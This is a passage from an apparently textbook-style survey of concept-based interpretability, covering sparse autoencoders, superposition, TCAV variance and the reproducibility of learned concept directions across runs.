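Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods all solve one problem, dictionary learning. They minimise ‖A − UV‖² and differ only in the restrictions they place on U and V:

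| Method | Restriction | An activation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | One direction |
| PCA | The directions are perpendicular | A mixture of all directions, with plus and minus signs |
| Non-negative factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V have no negative entries | A sum of some directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U, with few non-zero entries per row | A sum of a few directions from a large dictionary |

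The restriction decides which concepts a method can find. If every picture in a class shows a dog's head, the head adds little variation, and PCA may miss it. K-means would include the head, but its direction is the average of a group, with no comparison average subtracted. It therefore contains everything that the pictures in the group share. (Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this in ACE itself by passing the segments to TCAV, which fits a CAV against a comparison set.)

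### Why there may be more concepts than dimensions

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look for perhaps 10 to 25 directions per class. A whole network may represent far more concepts, even more than any of its layers has dimensions. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more nearly perpendicular ones, because their maximum number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the typical cosine similarity between random directions in D dimensions is proportional to 1/√D, which is about 0.03 for D = 1,000.

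Storing more concepts than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because if two concepts' directions are not quite perpendicular, an activation that contains one concept looks as if it contains a little of the other. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent from most inputs, since overlapping concepts then seldom appear together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They gave a network five quantities of unequal importance and trained it to compress them into two numbers and then recover all five. When the quantities were usually non-zero, the network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced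 like the corners of a pentagon.

The network could do this only because it applied ReLU at the end. When only one quantity is present and an overlap between two directions produces a negative number, ReLU sets that number to zero, so the overlap adds no error. Without ReLU, any overlap adds to the error, so storing a third quantity in two dimensions never lowers the total error.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues informally that common and important concepts tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less harm to the network's performance. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. If they do apply, a single unit will often respond to several unrelated concepts, and a method that returns no more directions than the layer has dimensions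 will miss some concepts.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such an oversized set of directions. Researchers studied SAEs and the related technique of sparse coding long before language models, and the first SAEs trained on large language models appeared in 2023 and 2024. The analyst collects activations from one layer of a finished model, which stays unchanged, and trains the SAE to reproduce each activation a in two steps:

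z = σ(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D z + b_D

The encoder, the first line, turns the activation into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder, the second line, rebuilds the activation as a sum, with each latent zⱼ multiplying its own decoder direction dⱼ:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_D

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examines a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents, of which at most 256 are active at a time.

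A two-dimensional example shows how three concepts can share two numbers. Take three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and both constants are zero. An activation that contains only the first concept, at strength 2, is 2·d₁ = (2, 0). The pre-activations are its dot products with the three directions, (2, −1, −1). ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2·d₁ exactly.

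If two concepts are present, the encoder gets their strengths wrong. The activation 2·d₁ + 2·d₂ has pre-activations (1, 1, −2), so ReLU gives (1, 1, 0) and the SAE detects both concepts at half their true strength. For 2·d₁ + d₂, the encoder outputs (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the second concept. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no encoder could recover them.

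The function σ determines which latents stay active. Three are common, and their effects differ when the pre-activations are, for example, (1.5, 0.2, −1.7), where 0.2 might be interference:

| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative numbers to zero | (1.5, 0.2, 0) |
| ReLU with a constant of −0.5 | Subtract 0.5 first | (1, 0, 0) |
| TopK, with K = 1 | Keep the K largest | (1.5, 0, 0) |
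| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | Keep numbers at or above the threshold | (1.5, 0, 0) |

Plain ReLU can remove the interference only by subtracting a constant, which also reduces the real signal. TopK and JumpReLU keep the signal at full size. TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input, however many concepts the input contains, whereas JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, so the number can vary.

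Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active latents:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × penalty(z)

The penalty can be the sum of the latents' absolute values, as in the standard objective described by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. This penalty makes every active latent too small. If only d₁ is present at strength 2, the loss is (2 − z₁)² + λz₁, which is lowest at z₁ = 2 − λ/2, so λ = 0.4 gives 1.8 instead of 2. The decoder directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the reconstruction.

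JumpReLU SAEs usually penalise the number of active latents, which does not shrink the latents' activations. Most small changes to the weights leave that number unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero and training has to use an approximate gradient instead. TopK SAEs need no penalty because K limits the number of active latents.

Neither term of the loss depends on the model's output or on what people consider a concept. Many different dictionaries can reproduce the same activations about equally well, and SAEs trained from different random starts often learn different ones.

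### Why the decoder direction stands for the concept

Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels. They take the decoder direction as the concept vector, based on Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns.

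Suppose the decoder directions of two latents are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both concepts often appear together. To read z₁ correctly from z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, the encoder needs a direction whose dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. That direction is (1, −0.75), about 37 degrees away from d₁. Its second entry cancels the other concept, just as a classifier cancels unrelated contrast. Adding more of the first concept moves the activation along d₁, so sensitivity to that concept should be measured along d₁ rather than along (1, −0.75).

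The decoder is closer to a mean difference. When the latents' values are held fixed, the decoder is trained to predict each entry of the activation from them, much as Pahde and colleagues predict it from a label. The decoder therefore has a similar weakness and picks up anything that regularly occurs with the concept, unless another latent accounts for it.

### How latents get their names

An SAE returns numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually start by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Since an SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, researchers often have another model describe those inputs.

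Lanza and colleagues did this for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each latent, they took the five pictures with the highest average activation, blacked out the parts that did not activate it, and asked a larger model to name the shared concept. They also gave the larger model the question and answer that came with each picture, which an earlier method had not done.

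To check the descriptions, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. They tested whether each description matched its own pictures better than the other descriptions did. With the new method it did 45% of the time, compared with 15% for the earlier method. Part of the gain probably arose because the new method produced fewer visual descriptions from the same 5,000 latents (470, plus 132 that covered both pictures and text, against 1,391 for the earlier method), so each was compared with fewer others.

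A description of a latent based on its strongest examples can be too narrow or too broad for the weaker ones. Labelled data allows a stricter check. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they calculated the share of words that activated a latent, and predicted the tag if that share exceeded a threshold. A good match has high precision (most posts above the threshold have the tag) and high recall (most posts with the tag are above the threshold). High precision with low recall suggests that the latent represents a subcategory, such as one team instead of baseball as a whole.

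Matching latents to a list of concepts also shows which concepts seem to be missing. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP and gave each latent the best-fitting name from a list. When the list held 1,197 simple visual concepts, 96% of the names matched at least one latent. The share fell to 73% and 55% for two larger lists derived from ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train the SAE, and to 28% for a list of 20,000 common English words. The true gaps are probably smaller, because each latent gets only one name, so a name can go unmatched when a near-synonym fits better. A list of common words is also bound to include some that name nothing visible.

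Some researchers use supervision to add the missing concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues delete the latents that are hardest to interpret or use, then train new ones on concepts the analyst has listed. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one part of the dictionary to predict whether and where named concepts appear in a picture, and leaves the other part free to represent the rest. The named part has the same limitation as a CAV, because somebody has to choose its concepts beforehand.

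### From a latent to the model's output

Reconstruction, like decodability, does not establish use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards, which a network may represent in detail without using it to recognise the dog. TCAV's measure of sensitivity carries over directly. Since the reconstruction is a sum of latents times decoder directions, the chain rule gives

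∂hₖ / ∂zⱼ = ∇hₖ · dⱼ

where hₖ again computes the logit of class k from an activation. If dⱼ has length 1, this is the conceptual sensitivity with v = dⱼ, as Fel and colleagues point out for dictionary directions in general. Strictly, the gradient applies at the reconstruction â. To get it at the real activation, the analyst adds the error a − â back as a constant.

A latent also has a value for each input, which a CAV does not provide by itself. Multiplying the two gives the latent's attribution:

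attribution of latent j = zⱼ × (∇hₖ · dⱼ)

If a "striped" latent has a sensitivity of 0.5, its attribution is 2 in a picture where its value is 4, and 0 in a picture where it is inactive. TCAV would treat the two pictures alike. Attributions vary between pictures even at the last hidden layer of many classifiers, where a latent's sensitivity is the same for every picture.

At that layer the logit is a weighted sum g · a + c, and attributions divide it up exactly:

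logit = Σⱼ zⱼ(g · dⱼ) + g · b_D + g · (a − â) + c

The third term is the contribution of what the SAE did not reconstruct. In earlier layers, an attribution only approximates the effect of removing the latent. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0), the latent's value is 5, and the later layers compute max(0, a₁ − 3). The output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the attribution is 5, but removing the latent lowers the output by only 2.

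Integrated gradients, an older attribution method that Fel and colleagues adapt to concepts, corrects this by averaging the gradient as the latent rises from 0 to its actual value. Here the gradient along d₁ is 0 until the latent reaches 3, then 1 from 3 to 5, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying that average by the latent's value of 5 gives an attribution of 2.

CRAFT avoids gradients because they become noisier further from the output. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times with new numbers, and measures the share of the output's variance due to each concept. This share is called a Sobol index. If the output is 2m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the first term has four times the variance of the second, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. An output of −2m₁ + m₂ would give the same indices, so a Sobol index measures how much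 a concept affects the output but not whether it raises or lowers it.

An analyst who does have labelled examples can also fit a CAV to the latents. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, did this for models that grade spoken English, to check whether a speaker's first language, age or gender affected the grade. They ran the activations through an SAE's encoder, trained a linear classifier on the latents, and mapped its weight vector u back through the decoder:

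v = W_D u / ‖W_D u‖

The decoder is linear, so a step along u in the latents moves the reconstruction along v. The analyst can then compute sensitivity along v as with any other CAV. Labroo and colleagues found that the SAE made the concepts easier to separate but weakened the measured sensitivity, especially in layers with few dimensions. They point out that v can contain only what the SAE has learned to reconstruct.

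Mapping a filter back through the decoder doesn't turn it into a pattern, because some weights in u may still serve only to cancel other latents. A negative weight on an inactive latent also describes a reduction that the SAE cannot make. Replacing the classifier with a mean difference would avoid the cancelling but add little by itself, because the difference between the average latents, mapped through the decoder, is the difference between the average reconstructions. The SAE can make that direction cleaner only if the analyst keeps some latents and discards others.

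### Cones and curves

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that supervised and unsupervised concepts share one geometry. Their supervised examples are concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict scores for labelled concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Both these models and SAEs have a set of directions d₁, …, dₘ and amounts that cannot be negative. All the sums

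α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0

form a cone. On this view, the two approaches differ only in how they choose the cone, and a good SAE should contain the labelled concepts in its cone, preferably as sums of only a few directions.

Being inside the cone is weak evidence. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the cone of a trained SAE covered 17% of the labelled directions (measured by squared length), while that of an SAE with random weights covered 87%. The three directions at 120 degrees show how this can happen, because their cone is the entire plane and so contains every possible concept. The trained SAE did better on a different test, in which its latents predicted 71% of the variation in the labelled concept scores, compared with 32% for the random one. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

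The unification is also loose. Any set of directions generates a cone, and PCA, which the unification includes among the unsupervised methods, has coefficients of both signs, while a cone allows only nonnegative ones. The directions in a bottleneck model are classifier weights, which act as filters, and these can differ widely from decoder directions even for the same concept.

A more basic objection is that some concepts are not single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, including years, temperatures, colours and days of the week, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations lay along curved shapes with few dimensions, which they call manifolds, though they admit the word is "partly hope". Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for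 Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects the output.

A group of latents can represent such a shape in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, the same small group of latents represents every point on the curve. A circle around the origin needs at least three latents, because latents cannot be negative. If they could, two would be enough. In tiling, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, such as one day of the week. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant latents overlap.

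All five types of SAE in the study were closest to dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well after they outnumbered the dimensions it occupied. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. An analyst who examined one of these latents alone would have trouble recognising it as part of a representation of time.

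Sensitivity along a single latent can also mislead. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, with Wednesday at (1, 0), and the "Wednesday" latent has decoder direction (1, 0). Moving along the circle towards Thursday starts in the perpendicular direction, (0, 1). If the gradient of some logit is also (0, 1), the logit's sensitivity to "Wednesday" is zero, even though the logit depends on the day.

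The two views are compatible, since a cone can contain a whole circle. But the cone also contains many points that don't correspond to any day, and knowing that a point is in the cone doesn't tell us whether it is one of them. Bhalla and colleagues examined one layer of one model and chose concepts with a natural order or cycle, so the evidence doesn't show that most concepts are curved. A concept such as "striped" may still be close to a single direction, which their framework treats as the simplest kind of manifold.

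To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents are active together and which exclude each other. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, this grouped the latents correctly, while comparing the angles between decoder directions did not. The model also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They regard the grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the statistics it relies on less clear.

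## What changes when the analysis is repeated

Every method described so far depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model under study. The analyst picks the layer, the photographs that illustrate the concept, and the random pictures to compare them with. A sparse autoencoder also starts training from random weights. If an equally reasonable choice would have produced a different answer, the result reflects the choice that was made as well as the model.

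### New random pictures, new vector

Someone who recomputes a "striped" CAV with the same striped photographs and fresh random ones gets a somewhat different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau proved how quickly this difference shrinks. They keep the concept examples fixed, draw N random comparison examples, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Write w_N for the resulting weight vector. As N grows,

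√N (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ

where w_∞ is the vector that the classifier approaches with unlimited random examples. The variance of the CAV, added up over its entries, therefore falls as 1/N. Ten times as many random pictures cut it to a tenth, and cut the typical distance from w_∞ to about a third.

The result is easiest to see for the mean difference m₊ − m₋. The concept average m₊ stays the same from run to run, and m₋ is an average of N independent draws, so its variance is that of a single draw divided by N. The proof for logistic regression is longer and requires four conditions. First, the random activations must surround the average concept activation, with some lying a fixed distance beyond it in every direction. Second, as random examples increasingly outnumber concept examples, the classifier's constant b must fall at a rate that makes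 N·eᵇ approach a fixed number. Third, extreme activations must be rare, which is always true if activations are bounded. Fourth, w_N must approach a limit. This last condition assumes that the CAV converges, so the theorem establishes only how fast it does so.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked the rate on pictures, census records, film reviews and models that combine pictures with text, with N between 10 and 300. In one layer of ResNet-50, their fitted curves imply that going from 10 to 300 random pictures lowers the variance by 95% for the mean difference, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for a linear support vector machine. The original TCAV software trains the support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the examples in random order and may add variance that extra pictures cannot remove.

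### Why the score can vary after the vector has settled

For a single zebra picture, the sensitivity S is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so it also varies less as N grows. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability that it is positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ / σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If μ = 0.2σ, the sensitivity is positive in 74% of runs with 10 random pictures and in 98% of runs with 100. If μ = 0, it is positive in half of all runs, whatever N is. The sensitivity itself gets closer and closer to zero, but TCAV records only its sign, and the sign remains a coin toss.

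Averaging over many zebra pictures may not help, because every picture in a run uses the same CAV. If a fifth of the pictures have the same gradient and μ = 0, their signs flip together, and the TCAV score changes by 0.2 between runs when they do. A μ of exactly zero is probably rare, but a μ near zero has much the same effect for any realistic N. At μ = 0.05σ, the sign is right in 56% of runs with 10 random pictures, 81% with 300, and 98% with 1,600.

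In many of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. Their fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the ResNet-50 layer, which is tolerable, but at about 0.15 for one layer of a film-review classifier, which is enough to change a score of 0.65 to 0.5. Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s. They therefore recommend splitting a limited set of random pictures across several runs for a stable score, but using the whole set in one run for a stable CAV.

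### α-TCAV and the case against splitting

Schnoor and colleagues object to the splitting. A CAV computed from a fifth of the pictures has five times the variance, so its sensitivities have the wrong sign more often, and averaging five such scores pulls the result towards 0.5. α-TCAV instead computes one CAV from all the pictures and gives each input the smooth score

Φ(α S(x))

As α grows, the score approaches the original TCAV score. As α shrinks towards zero, every input scores 0.5.

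Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for α. With α = √N/σ, the result is the probability that μ is positive given the observed sensitivity, for an analyst who started with no preference for any value of μ. With α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, the expected score is the same as for an average over s separate runs, but it varies less. For one input and s = 5, their formulas give:

| Score | Standard deviation if μ = 0 | Expected score if μ = 2σ/√N |
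|---|---|---|
| Original TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Average over five CAVs | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five CAVs | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, as a probability | 0.29 | 0.92 |

The original score shows a real effect most clearly, but it also varies the most between runs when a concept has no effect. Splitting the sample makes the score vary less but understates the real effect. The matched version of α-TCAV also understates it, with slightly less variation.

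Smoothing reduces the constant variance but doesn't eliminate it. Both formulas make α grow with √N, which exactly offsets the shrinking sensitivity when μ = 0. For a given s, the standard deviations stay at 0.18 and 0.29 however many pictures the analyst adds. With a fixed α, the scatter would vanish as N grows, but the score would no longer have either interpretation. The probability version measures how sure the analyst can be of the sign rather than the size of the concept's effect on the output, so it approaches 0 or 1 as N grows whenever μ differs from zero, even if the effect is minute.

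To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues estimate the CAV's covariance matrix once and use it to calculate a separate standard deviation for each input's sensitivity. The standard deviations differ because the effect of scatter in the CAV depends on each input's gradient. Their guarantee of lower variance assumes the matrix is known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it from the same few hundred pictures.

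The test used bird photographs, with ten visual attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 examples per CAV. The CAV was recomputed 250 times in each setting. The matched version had the lowest variance and the original TCAV score had the highest. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so its main benefit is to show more clearly how far to trust each score.

### What counts as chance

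Nicolson and colleagues measure a baseline with random CAVs, which matches the theoretical baseline of 0.5 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. If the logit did not respond to a layer for 20% of the inputs, random CAVs would have an average score of 0.4 at that layer. A concept scoring 0.45 would then seem to lower the logit when compared with the theoretical 0.5, but raise it when compared with the measured 0.4, so the measured baseline is safer.

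Neither baseline allows for chance in the choice of concept pictures. Suppose an analyst treats 50 random photographs with nothing in common as a concept, and compares them with 50 fresh random photographs in each of 500 runs. By chance, the average activation of the fixed 50 will differ slightly from the general average, and it will differ in the same direction in every run. If the analyst uses mean differences at a layer where every input has the same gradient, and the averages follow a normal distribution, the score averaged over the runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A t-test against 0.5 would then give a significant result for this meaningless concept about nine times in ten.

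Random CAVs vary more when each is trained on a fresh pair of sets, which makes Nicolson and colleagues' test harder to pass. But thirty CAVs that share one concept set are still not independent samples of the concept. An analyst can get a fairer baseline by running the whole procedure on several fixed random sets, one at a time, and counting how many score as far from 0.5 as the real concept does.

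### A different layer

Nicolson and colleagues also studied whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. Let F be the function that turns an activation at the earlier layer into one at the later layer. They call the CAVs v₁ and v₂ consistent if

F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂ for every activation a

so that a step along v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as a step along v₂ in the later one. They prove that a continuous and differentiable F can satisfy this only if it has the form

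F(a) = p(a) + Ma + b

where M is a non-zero matrix, b is a constant and p repeats itself with period v₁. To see why, choose M so that Mv₁ = v₂ and subtract Ma from F. What remains has the same value at a and at a + v₁, so it must be periodic along v₁. A purely linear F qualifies, but a trained network is unlikely to compute a function that happens to repeat at exactly the length and direction of a CAV. ReLU shows how the condition fails in practice. A step of 1 starting from −2 leaves max(0, a) unchanged, while the same step starting from 2 raises it by 1, and no single v₂ matches both.

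The condition is stricter than TCAV needs, because it applies to full-length steps and requires exact equality everywhere, while TCAV uses only the signs of the effects of tiny steps. Two CAVs can fail the condition and still give the same score, so how often their scores disagree matters more.

To measure how well layers agree, Nicolson and colleagues calculated q for each pair of a concept and a class, where q is the share of layers with a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is |2q − 1|, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for networks trained on Elements, a synthetic set of pictures of coloured and textured shapes, and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An analyst who picked a layer at random would get the minority answer about 8% of the time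 on Elements and 7% on ImageNet.

The disagreements are concentrated in certain pairs. The consistency score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. The layers split evenly for 5.5% of the pairs on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet.

In one Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at another. Linear classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, so a CAV's failure to find its concept did not cause the contradiction. In the ResNet-50, "striped" raised the logits for tiger and leopard at a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different part of the concept. If so, conflicting scores from different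 layers can both be correct, and a claim that the model is sensitive to stripes needs evidence from several layers.

### Different concept pictures

Replacing the concept set can change a CAV more than drawing new random pictures. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets give steadier CAVs, but two datasets that illustrate a concept differently will still produce different CAVs, however many pictures each contains.

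The comparison set matters in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per feature. When they compared these with random images of skin lesions, the linear classifiers reached accuracies of only 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. Random images are a poor contrast because some of them also show streaks. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which have no medical meaning, reached 80–90%, so the CAVs for medically relevant features were less reliable than those for irrelevant ones.

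Even the position of the concept within the pictures can matter. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". A CAV from pictures with stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, but the score of a CAV from pictures with stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. The difference is correct here, because the class depends on where the stripes are. But such an effect can mislead an analyst who has not noticed that all the striped objects in a concept set are in the same place.

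Brown and Kvinge (2022) report in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that deliberate changes to concept pictures, too small for a person to notice easily, can make a relevant concept look irrelevant or vice versa.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept set, but its latents depend on the random weights from which training starts. To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to match their latents, because latent 12 in one has no particular connection with latent 12 in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one to one with the highest possible average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times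 and both similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of up to 46 degrees).

Even by this fairly generous standard, most latents did not recur. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same activations of the small language model Pythia 160M in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

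Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per input reduced it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on absolute values overlapped with one another more than TopK SAEs did. These differences help explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that more than 90% of latents recurred.

Some of the latents without a match were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside words. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but should not be taken as a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

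Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The smaller dictionary probably explains part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results, and the looser matching criterion, which compares only decoder directions, may explain some more.

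The unstable latents, the smaller group, mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for the stable latents, and they responded more often to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

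They also argue that different runs often describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

Each set has three perpendicular directions of length 1 and spans the whole three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so all of them would count as unmatched at a threshold of 0.7.

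In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions. Two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance, so overlap alone is weak evidence that the region is reproducible. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE, which worked almost as well on another. The region is therefore partly reproducible, which gives some support to studying it as a whole, but not to naming a single latent in it.

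The amount of training data also has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one variant of TopK, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% at 5 million to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference well before 50 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents would recur. In two of the three matched pairs presented in the paper, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. Different random starts might lower these shares further.

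They also prove that, under certain conditions, a run on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as a run on all of it. One condition is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of the latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the example with three dimensions, more data will not determine which of them a run finds.

Latents can also be fragile within a single SAE. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a text can alter which concepts the latents appear to show, while hardly affecting the language model's own activations.

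### Dictionaries with less freedom

One response is to restrict which dictionaries an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A direction therefore cannot point to a region of the space without data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first use K-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster averages. A relaxed version lets each direction differ slightly from the weighted average.

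Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on DINOv2, an image model, using several random seeds. The average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.54 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version. Both reconstructed about 89% of the variation in the activations. Two variants of non-negative matrix factorisation were just as stable but reconstructed only 55% and 67%.

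Part of this stability may come from the set-up. The published pseudocode starts the weights at fixed values, so two runs that use the same cluster averages begin with the same dictionary, whatever the random seed. The archetypal directions also resemble one another more than the TopK directions do. A single shared direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK, so even wrongly matched directions look somewhat similar.

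Fel and colleagues also made collages of known objects and measured how accurately the best single latent for each object detected it. With DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK, so the constraint that improves stability does not seem to make the SAE worse at detecting concepts.

*Aligned Training* (2026) restricts the SAE differently, by requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B with different seeds were also more similar to one another. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of many SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

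### Stable directions that mislead

An analyst can get identical results by reusing the same seed and the same pictures. Agreement across different seeds and samples is more informative, but a direction that stays stable across them can still have the wrong name. Schnoor and colleagues computed two directions for each attribute in their bird photographs. One was the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. The other was the same difference calculated within each species and then averaged over species, so that it would not pick up other traits of the species in which the attribute is common. The share of inputs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two directions.

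More data can even make such a problem look worse. As the number of examples per CAV grew, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the result for the species-balanced direction. The random error shrank, which made the systematic difference between the two directions easier to see.

The model may not use a direction even if it is stable across runs. If a layer encodes a concept clearly but later layers do not use it, the CAV can be almost identical in every run while μ is zero for every input. The TCAV score varies most when μ is zero, so a score that changes between runs while the CAV does not may be a sign that the concept has little effect on the output.

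## Tests on models whose workings are known

To check that a result is correct, and not just consistent between runs, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. They usually get one by controlling the training data. For example, if a bird's wings are the only clue to its class, a network that classifies the birds well must be using the wings. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can go further and generate the activations from a list of directions.

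### Pictures with captions

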